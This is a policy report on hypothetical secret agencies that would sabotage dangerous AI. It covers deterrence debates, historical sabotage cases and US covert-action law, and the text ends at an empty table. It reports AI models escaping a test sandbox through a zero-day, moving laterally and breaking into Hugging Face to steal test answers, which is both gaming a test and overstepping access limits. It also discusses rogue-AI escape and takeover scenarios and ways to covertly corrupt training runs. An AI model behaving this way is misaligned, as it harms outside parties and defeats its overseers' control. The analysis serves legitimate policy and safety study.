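# Secret agencies for stopping dangerous AI: who would authorise, check and punish them

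## What such an agency would be, and who is proposing its methods

A secret agency for stopping dangerous AI would be a state body that looks for AI systems it considers a threat and disables them through espionage, sabotage or cyberattack, while hiding what it does. The idea combines a worry from AI research, that advanced systems may escape their makers' control, with the methods of intelligence services, which have long carried out sabotage abroad. The precedent usually cited is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Since 2025, several strategists have discussed sabotaging AI projects in a similar way.

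No government appears to have acknowledged an agency whose only task is stopping dangerous AI, though a secret one could exist. For now, "the agency" means a hypothetical one, and any account of how a government would run it has to be based on existing services.

Unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for a system can no longer correct it or shut it down. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot that flatters its users against its maker's wishes is unaligned, but its maker can easily switch it off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes armies and economies that come to depend on AI too heavily to turn it off, even if no system ever disobeys. It also describes two faster routes to loss of control, in which one person deliberately releases a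 capable system without safeguards or automated AI research runs ahead of the people supervising it. Sabotage might help against either of those, but it would be useless or worse against slow dependence, because shutting down the AI would itself be disastrous.

Intelligence lawyers distinguish covert actions from clandestine operations. A covert action is meant to change conditions abroad while hiding the sponsoring government's role. In a clandestine operation, the sponsor hides the operation itself, whether or not it would deny involvement. Tapping a laboratory's internal messages is clandestine, and it works only while nobody notices. Causing a power failure to ruin a training run is covert if people can see the failure but not who caused it.

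Oversight is review of an agency by people outside its chain of command, before, during or after it acts. Accountability is a stricter requirement, a duty to explain an action and to bear consequences if it was wrong. A committee that can read every file but cannot punish anyone provides oversight with very little accountability. Reviewers can read the files only if they have a clearance, which is official permission to see secret information up to a given level.

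### The escapes of July 2026

In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's models resembled, on a small scale, what the agency would exist to stop. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which it never meant to release, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the outside. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability.

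According to OpenAI (2026), the sandbox had no direct internet access, only a proxy server from which the models could fetch software packages. The models got through the proxy by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw its vendor did not know about. They then gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its servers with stolen credentials and more zero-days, and took the answers from its production database. Along the way they used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services, one of which they used to relay their traffic and another to store data.

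The models were unaligned by the definition above, because OpenAI had set them to hacking but had not told them to target an outside party. Their aim was still narrow, as OpenAI found no motive beyond solving the test. Loss of control is harder to establish. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so it could still shut it down, and its account does not mention the models copying themselves to other machines. All this comes from OpenAI's description of an accident in its own laboratory. By 29 July it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what had happened.

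The delay in identifying the culprit in the Hugging Face breach is a problem for anyone designing an agency. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it did not know which model was behind it. By then, the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI identified its own models as the source the following week. A state agency watching from outside could have attributed the same traffic to a criminal gang or a foreign service, and acted on that.

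The episode also counts against the need for an agency, because no spies took part. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion and stopped it on their own systems, and they had begun reconstructing it by the time OpenAI's team made contact.

Anthropic, a rival developer, then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside companies. These cases were less dramatic than OpenAI's, in which the models had created their own access. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, explains that an outside vendor had given the Claude models internet access they should not have had.

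### What MI6 tracks

Intelligence services already watch for some dangers from AI. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) quotes Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, as telling the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026 that MI6 and its partner agencies were tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" in which AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* also lists attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the world economy.

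Those are mostly dangers from people who misuse AI. Metreweli came closer to discussing loss of control when she said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was "imminent". She wanted mechanisms to keep AI from outgrowing humans' ability to oversee it. She also said that MI6 was "with the labs", which suggests some regular contact with developers.

Tracking, though, means gathering intelligence, which is far from sabotage. The remedies Gulf News reports were all open: developers should let outsiders test their systems, humans should stay involved in key decisions, and Britain would seek an international agreement through the G20. The speech is good evidence that a secret service is concerned about runaway AI, but it is no evidence that MI6 plans to attack anything.

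One passage in the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, is relevant to sabotage. Metreweli said states have no doctrine or settled norms for hostile acts that fall short of war. Without these, she said, "it can be hard to know when to act and how to respond", and the risk of miscalculation grows. She was talking about hostile acts in general, which would include a secret attack on another country's AI project.

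### From watching to sabotage

The best-known argument for going further is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would launch its own in return.

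Their reasoning begins with a state that races to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state loses control of what it builds, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons so superior that its rivals survive only if it lets them. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They also have the means, because data centres are hard to protect. No current defence can shield one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A government that understands this will expect sabotage and should hesitate to start the race.

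The attacks escalate, starting with espionage. Agents read the developers' messages and get into their phones, often needing only a single zero-day in an iPhone or in the office chat program Slack. The next step is covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Hackers make the chips fail more often, or subtly disrupt the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developers may well blame bad luck.

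If that is not enough, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on the chips' cooling or a nearby power plant, and the victim will know it has been attacked. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The most severe step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Iran has already attacked data centres, though not to stop an AI system. In March 2026 it sent drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli bombardment. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The damaged buildings provided cloud computing to customers throughout the Middle East, and an attack meant to stop a model would also disrupt service for the data centre's other customers.

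MAIM is at its core a prediction rather than advice. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" and call this the default, a situation that great powers are already in whether they like it or not. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also reads the argument as a forecast. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar forecast using game theory. Root starts by treating the United States and China as players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither did. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in this model, but the players sabotage each other anyway. This result depends on the payoffs Root chose and on there being only one round. A government could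 use it to predict a rival's behaviour under those assumptions, but it doesn't show that sabotage is wise or lawful.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, advises states on how to keep the stand-off stable. It proposes that the powers agree on the steps of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also proposes building data centres far from cities, and inspections that would let a state tell a dangerous project from one that serves ordinary customers. It suggests that states expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects so that they don't have to use missiles.

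That last suggestion would require something like the agency, because somebody would have to collect information on foreign AI scientists, find the flaws and keep the attack code ready. Hendrycks and colleagues assign this work to "states". When they describe the arsenal, they do not say which body would hold it, who could order its use, or who would answer for a mistake. Critics dispute that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, but these gaps matter either way.

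A more recent proposal, *Superpowers and AGI*, is more specific about the government involved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it in August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He does not forecast when or whether it will arrive, but supposes that it is imminent or already here and asks what the United States and China would then do.

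Two of his recommendations concern secret action. The US government should run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and it should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The exercise would not commit anyone to an attack, but Stokes does include military strikes on Chinese data centres among the measures to think through. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. At an online event after publication, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI.

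The plan to steal fits poorly with the idea of an agency that stops dangerous AI. The MAIM ladder counts the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, one rung above spying, but a thief who copies a system leaves the original running and adds a second one. Stokes worries that America might fall behind, and a service that followed his plan could spread the kind of AI that another service had orders to destroy. He is also less sure than Hendrycks and colleagues that the winner takes everything, because a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. If he is right, countries have less to gain from a risky attack.

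### Three possible targets

Both proposals are about a rival state's project, which is only one of the agency's possible targets. A government that is attacked can retaliate, and the legal questions are about sovereignty, the use of force and who at home may approve a covert action.

A private laboratory in the agency's own country is different because its owners and staff have rights that the country's courts enforce, and the government can usually get what it wants openly, by inspection or court order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would take the open route by requiring developers to keep the means to shut down their most advanced models. A secret attack on a domestic company would need some explanation of why ordinary law was not enough.

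An AI system that has already escaped may have no owner who can control it, and it runs on other people's computers. In July 2026, the affected parties were Hugging Face and the holders of a few online accounts, none of whom had done anything wrong. If the system had copies in several countries, the agency would be breaking into bystanders' property under several legal systems at once, perhaps without knowing whose property it was.

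### The example operation

The following case is invented and is not based on any real company, country or AI system. This report uses it to test each of the checks on the agency in turn.

The agency has signs that an AI model is copying itself out of a data centre in a foreign country. Its analysts see large encrypted transfers, about the size of the model's weights, going to rented servers elsewhere. They estimate that in 36 hours there will be too many copies to find. The agency has code that would corrupt the system, and an officer who can get it into the data centre. But the data centre also serves hospitals, and the agency's engineers cannot promise that the code won't damage the hospitals' records.

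The signs have other explanations. The company that runs the model may be making a backup, or a thief may be stealing the model. The foreign government may be moving its own project to safety, in which case the agency would be attacking a state rather than a runaway machine. And the company may still have a working off switch, so a phone call would do more good than the code. But a call would reveal that the agency can see inside the data centre, and if the government there is behind the transfers, it would have the rest of the 36 hours to finish them.

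## How action against dangerous AI can itself cause harm

The hospitals in the example operation are in danger only because they share a data centre with the agency's target. Such an operation could also go wrong if the agency attacked the wrong system, lost control of its own tools, gave a rival something useful, started a war, or decided in advance that stopping the AI was worth almost any damage. Governments have made versions of all these mistakes in cases that did not involve AI.

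### The wrong target

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had chosen the target because its officers thought the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which stood a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that this was the only target the CIA had nominated in the campaign. China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

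The source of an AI attack may be much harder to establish than the address of an embassy. RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise on how officials might respond before they know who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, called Robot Insurgency, over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

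In the game's first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks follow around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

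The players' advice depended on who they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so acting on a wrong guess would also rule out the right response. Fear of further attacks made players favour more aggressive measures even when they were unsure who was responsible.

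Attribution was bound to matter in this game because the designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, and four sessions can't show what a real cabinet would do. Still, the players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Most of these steps are defensive, and a government could take many of them openly.

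Better detection would help less than one might expect, because systems that are truly out of control are presumably rare. Suppose the agency screens 10,000 AI systems and 1% of them, or 100, are out of control. Its test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so an alarm is right 95 times in 590, or about 16% of the time. In general, if *p* is the share of systems out of control, *s* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the share of safe systems that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

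*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous systems. If it were one in a thousand, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. In the original example, a second test with the same error rates, run on the 590 flagged systems, would leave about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones. The agency would be right 78% of the time, but would have missed about ten of the 100 dangerous systems. These figures hold only if the two tests fail for different reasons. Two programs that examine the same network traffic may both flag the same backup as an escape. A source inside the company would be a better second test, if the agency has time to find one.

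If several countries had such agencies, the most easily alarmed one would in effect decide for all of them whether to act. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

### Tools that spread

The Stuxnet worm damaged its intended target, the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, while the operators' screens showed that all was normal. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed, and thought Stuxnet a plausible cause. Others doubt that the worm had much lasting effect. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that Iran's ability to enrich uranium grew while the worm was active.

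Stuxnet also infected many computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security firm Symantec, reported about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found the worm on its network.

Accounts differ on how the worm got out. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had built it and that a programming error let it leave the plant on an engineer's computer. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation. Symantec's researchers traced thousands of infections to five organisations in Iran, so the worm may instead have spread from suppliers before it reached the plant.

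Outside Natanz, Stuxnet apparently broke no machinery, because its destructive part ran only when it detected the specific equipment it was designed to attack. Owners of other infected computers mostly just had to remove it. Stuxnet is probably the best example for arguing that covert sabotage can be precise. But its spread also led to its discovery, which allowed researchers around the world to analyse its code.

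The spread of EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, did far more damage. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries.

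Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England and infected 595 general practices. Health officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. Patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care.

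The NSA did not attack those hospitals, and it isn't the only party to blame. The hospitals could have installed Microsoft's repair, and the auditors found that fairly simple precautions would have protected them. But the agency had kept the flaw secret for years because it was useful, and it could not recall the tool once it was out. Weeks later Russia's military used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine that also paralysed companies elsewhere, including the shipping line Maersk. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) gives a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage.

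An agency for stopping dangerous AI would need a stock of hacking tools, ready before it knew where it would use them. Each tool would depend on a flaw that the agency had chosen not to report, and the same flaw would be present in the computers of hospitals and companies in the agency's own country.

### Helping a rival by mistake

EternalBlue was stolen, but in Operation Merlin the CIA gave Iran nuclear designs on purpose. In early 2000, a Russian scientist who had emigrated to the United States went to Iran's mission in Vienna and delivered plans for a component that sets off a nuclear bomb. The plans contained deliberate errors, and the CIA hoped Iran would waste years on a design that didn't work.

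The journalist James Risen described the operation in *State of War* (2006). CIA witnesses and documents confirmed its outline in 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking it. Whether the operation helped Iran is disputed. According to Risen, the scientist noticed a flaw in the plans almost at once and hinted at it in a letter to the Iranians. Risen argued that Iranian experts could have separated the good parts of the plans from the bad. CIA officers rejected this at the trial and defended the operation as careful. No public evidence shows what Iran did with the plans.

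The operation may also have made the evidence about Iran's nuclear programme less reliable. Bloomberg reported in February 2015, citing two Western diplomats, that United Nations inspectors might have to reassess some of their evidence on Iran because an intelligence service had evidently been planting false designs. If an agency planted faulty research in a foreign AI laboratory, outside inspectors would have the same trouble telling which work was the laboratory's own.

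A deliberately flawed design is useful to a rival who finds the flaw. This risk seems greater with AI than it was with nuclear hardware, because developers can test software cheaply and often, and a laboratory that repaired a sabotaged training method would keep the parts that worked.

Captured models raise a similar problem. Some of RAND's players wanted to seize versions of the rogue AI and study them, which makes sense if the aim is to find a weakness. But the agency would then hold a copy of a system it had just judged too dangerous to exist, and that copy could leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit did.

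### Damage accepted in advance

A government can also cause damage deliberately, rather than through error or bad luck. Starting on 28 January 2011, Egypt's government shut down almost all of the country's internet for five days to stop mass protests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. The protests continued, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

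*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025, RAND PEA4361-1) assesses whether three measures on that scale or larger could stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Each is something the United States might do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened the survival of the government or of humanity.

The most destructive action is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows cut it to a tenth, so large data centres may have good protection. The power grid lacks such protection, so people might lose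 electricity and communications while the AI kept running from shielded machines or backups. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet is only a slightly better option. The United States could not physically disconnect a network with more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. It might be able to temporarily disrupt the systems that direct traffic or translate website names into numerical addresses. But routing depends heavily on companies outside the United States, and a capable AI might not need website names. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while banks, hospitals and utilities tried to operate offline.

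The remaining possibility is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue needs. Another would hunt down the rogue and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but they don't exist yet. The hunter might need as much independence as the rogue to beat it, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Vermeer treats an off switch for the vermin as ideal but optional, partly because the rogue might find and use it. An agency that released vermin without one would be deliberately letting software spread beyond its control, which the builders of Stuxnet may have done by accident.

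These conclusions apply to extreme, worldwide measures. Vermeer leaves out smaller ones, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and says they would probably be better wherever the government can identify the target. So the paper does not rule out the agency, but it suggests that the agency could be useful only early, before a system had spread, which is also when the evidence against the system would be weakest.

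### Provoking a war

Covert sabotage helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. From late 1961, the United States ran Operation Mongoose, a campaign of sabotage and subversion meant to bring down Fidel Castro's government. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later said he had put nuclear missiles in Cuba to defend it. Historians disagree about how much this motive mattered compared with his wish to catch up with America's missiles.

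The sabotage was also hard to stop. Washington called it off during the crisis, but some teams had already left. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, records in *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989) that one team blew up a Cuban factory on 8 November. Khrushchev had agreed eleven days earlier to remove the missiles, and the two governments were still settling the terms.

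Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would prevent crises over AI by discouraging states from racing to superintelligence. Most of the critics' objections concern what a rival can see. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare the idea with nuclear deterrence, which depends on an unmistakable event. A government can detect a missile launch, see who launched it and fire back. But AI improves gradually, so a state could move towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments might each expect to win a war. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing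 that its enemy has already compromised its systems.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of a false alarm in which American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to a breakthrough, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Spies could also miss a real breakthrough if it came from a better algorithm, which is harder to observe than chips or data centres. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. If each side knows that the other may panic, each has a reason to attack first.

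*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for why nuclear powers can afford to wait. A state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth at least

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102. With a one-in-ten chance, it must be worth 910. So the fear of retaliation keeps both sides from striking.

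In the paper's model of an AI race, there is no retaliation to fear. Waiting is not safe either, because a rival's project is a threat whether or not the rival keeps control of it, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. The model is about the decision to race rather than to sabotage, and its result depends on assuming that the winner takes everything.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects that assumption. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies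 the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the current proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project may also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

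Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even without a theory of sabotage. This seems right but incomplete. A government that fears its rival will think about sabotage anyway, and agreed inspections and steps of escalation should make a mistake less likely.

They also say that the proposal does have a red line, which is the point at which a large number of AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, which would leave time to respond. They don't think red lines must be exact. The United States has not said precisely which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. If all other communication fails, a state can use a limited act of sabotage to signal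 to a rival that it has gone too far.

That last argument works badly for a secret agency. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not require the victim to know who attacked, because the risk of sabotage may be enough to discourage a project. But sabotage only works as a warning if the developers recognise it as an attack. If covert sabotage of a training run goes as planned, they blame bad luck and learn nothing about anybody's red line. If they do suspect an attack, they may blame the wrong country.

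After reviewing both sides, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack hard enough to delay American AI by six months and, if it did attack, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they imply that the stand-off that defenders of sabotage want would probably not happen.

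The critics would instead make attacks less tempting. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States invest heavily in its ability to withstand AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. Mazarr's plan would still need intelligence services, mostly to watch and warn, because it relies on knowing early when an AI has escaped or who is behind an attack.

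### The example operation

Escapes are presumably much rarer than backups, so even with a very good detector, most of the encrypted transfers flagged as escapes would probably be backups. The agency needs evidence from outside the traffic, and the most obvious way to get it is by phone, though the agency is reluctant to call.

If the agency goes ahead, it will have trouble targeting its code as narrowly as Stuxnet, which looked for unusual industrial equipment. A copied AI model can run on the same kinds of server that store hospital records. The agency might also let its code follow the copies to the rented servers, where it could damage the files of people the agency doesn't know about.

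The officer would leave the code behind on somebody else's machines. The host country's engineers could study it, fix the flaw it exploited in their own systems, and use the code against others. If the officer also brought home a copy of the model for analysis, there would be one more copy to guard.

As the 36 hours run out, the agency may consider cutting power to the whole building. Whether that is worth the harm to patients depends on how many copies of the AI are already outside the building. If even one is running, the agency could shut down the hospitals' systems and still fail to stop the AI.

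If the transfers were the government moving its own project, that government would find a ruined AI system and hospitals without records, and would have to guess who had attacked it. It might retaliate against the wrong country. The agency could prevent that by admitting what it had done and why, but that would expose its officer and its access to the data centre.

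## Who can authorise an operation, and what the law forbids

The American president or a British minister can lawfully order the sabotage of an AI system abroad without first getting approval from a judge or the legislature. The law limits what they can approve, but most of the limits protect their own country's constitution, laws and residents. The limits give very little protection to a foreign hospital that shares a data centre with the target.

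### The president's finding

A US president who wants a covert action must issue a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary. Congress first required findings in 1974. It tightened the rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's government secretly sold weapons to Iran. The CIA had helped ship missiles there in November 1985 without a finding. Reagan signed one the next month to approve the CIA's help after the fact, and John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later destroyed it.

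The present rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50. The president must issue a finding that the covert action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The finding must name every government body that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and specify whether any outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service, will do so. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any American statute. The agency cannot spend money on the action until the president has issued the finding.

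In an emergency the president may approve an operation without a written finding, as long as somebody records the decision at the time and turns it into a written finding within 48 hours. The 48 hours are only for the paperwork, so the agency still needs the president's decision before it acts. Separate rules cover when to tell Congress.

Congress has to be told about an operation, but the U.S. Code expressly does not make the intelligence committees' approval a condition for starting one. No court reviews a finding in advance either. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the reporting rules also cover the use of cyber capabilities in a covert action.

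Section 3093 does not require a finding to address harm to bystanders. It does list the risk of deaths among the factors that decide whether a new step under an existing finding is significant enough to report to Congress. A president may weigh the danger to patients, and the lawyers probably would, but a finding that didn't mention the hospitals would still meet the statute's requirements.

Another weakness is that one finding can cover many operations, so the president might sign a general order to stop runaway AI abroad and leave the choice of targets to the agency. Something like this happened six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain terrorists. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention programme, published in 2014, found that this authorisation did not mention interrogation, yet the CIA later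 ran secret prisons where its officers tortured people.

The ban on breaking American statutes affects hacking operations because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to damage other people's computers without permission, including many computers abroad. The Act exempts the "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Courts have barely examined what this exemption covers, according to the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026) in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*. To qualify, a new agency would have to count as an intelligence agency, and someone could argue that destroying a model is not intelligence activity. Congress could settle both points in the law that created the agency, but it would then have to acknowledge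 that the agency existed.

The ban does not cover violations of foreign law. Nearly all sabotage abroad is a crime where it happens, so a finding that had to comply with foreign criminal law would be of little use.

Executive Order 12333, which Reagan issued in 1981, also forbids assassination and reserves peacetime covert action for the CIA unless the president determines that another agency is more likely to succeed. The new agency would need that determination. A president can amend the order without Congress, so these limits are weaker than those in the statute.

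### When the military does it

Section 3093 excludes operations that mainly gather intelligence from its definition of covert action, so the agency could watch a foreign data centre without a finding. It also excludes "traditional" military activities, and this exception could cover the sabotage itself.

In 1991 the congressional negotiators who wrote the definition explained that a "traditional" military activity is one in which a military commander is in control, fighting is under way or expected, and the United States acknowledges its role in the overall operation, even if it hides particular parts. That would exclude most secret attacks on a company's servers in peacetime.

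Congress made the exception much wider for cyberattacks in 2018. Under section 394 of Title 10, a secret military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity if the president or the defence secretary authorises it and it serves one of several purposes. One is defence against malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States. Another is carrying out a military plan, either in anticipation of hostilities or as the president or secretary directs. The section also covers preparations for such an operation.

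The president has to issue a finding for a CIA officer to plant code in a server, but the defence secretary's approval may be enough for the military's Cyber Command to plant the same code in the same server. Approval can also come from lower down the chain of command. Cooper and Chertoff recount that the first Trump administration replaced an elaborate system for coordinating cyber operations between departments with one meant to give military commanders more freedom.

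An operation can cross this line without the people involved changing jobs. Navy commandos under Admiral William McRaven killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said afterwards that it had been a covert operation under the intelligence rules and that he had been in overall charge. A government could presumably do the reverse and lend the agency's specialists to a military commander.

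Military rules would protect the hospitals better in one respect. The law of armed conflict gives medical services special protection and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. This law applies only in armed conflict, but Pentagon policy is to follow its basic principles in other operations too. A commander would therefore have to consider the patients before acting, which section 3093 does not require of a president. However, fewer senior people may have to approve an attack under military rules.

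### Ordering a shutdown at home

At home, a government could simply order a company to switch off its AI. Legislators in the US and the UK have drafted such a power. Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July as H.R. 9917. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the campaign group's work with Sobel on the amendment.

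| | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
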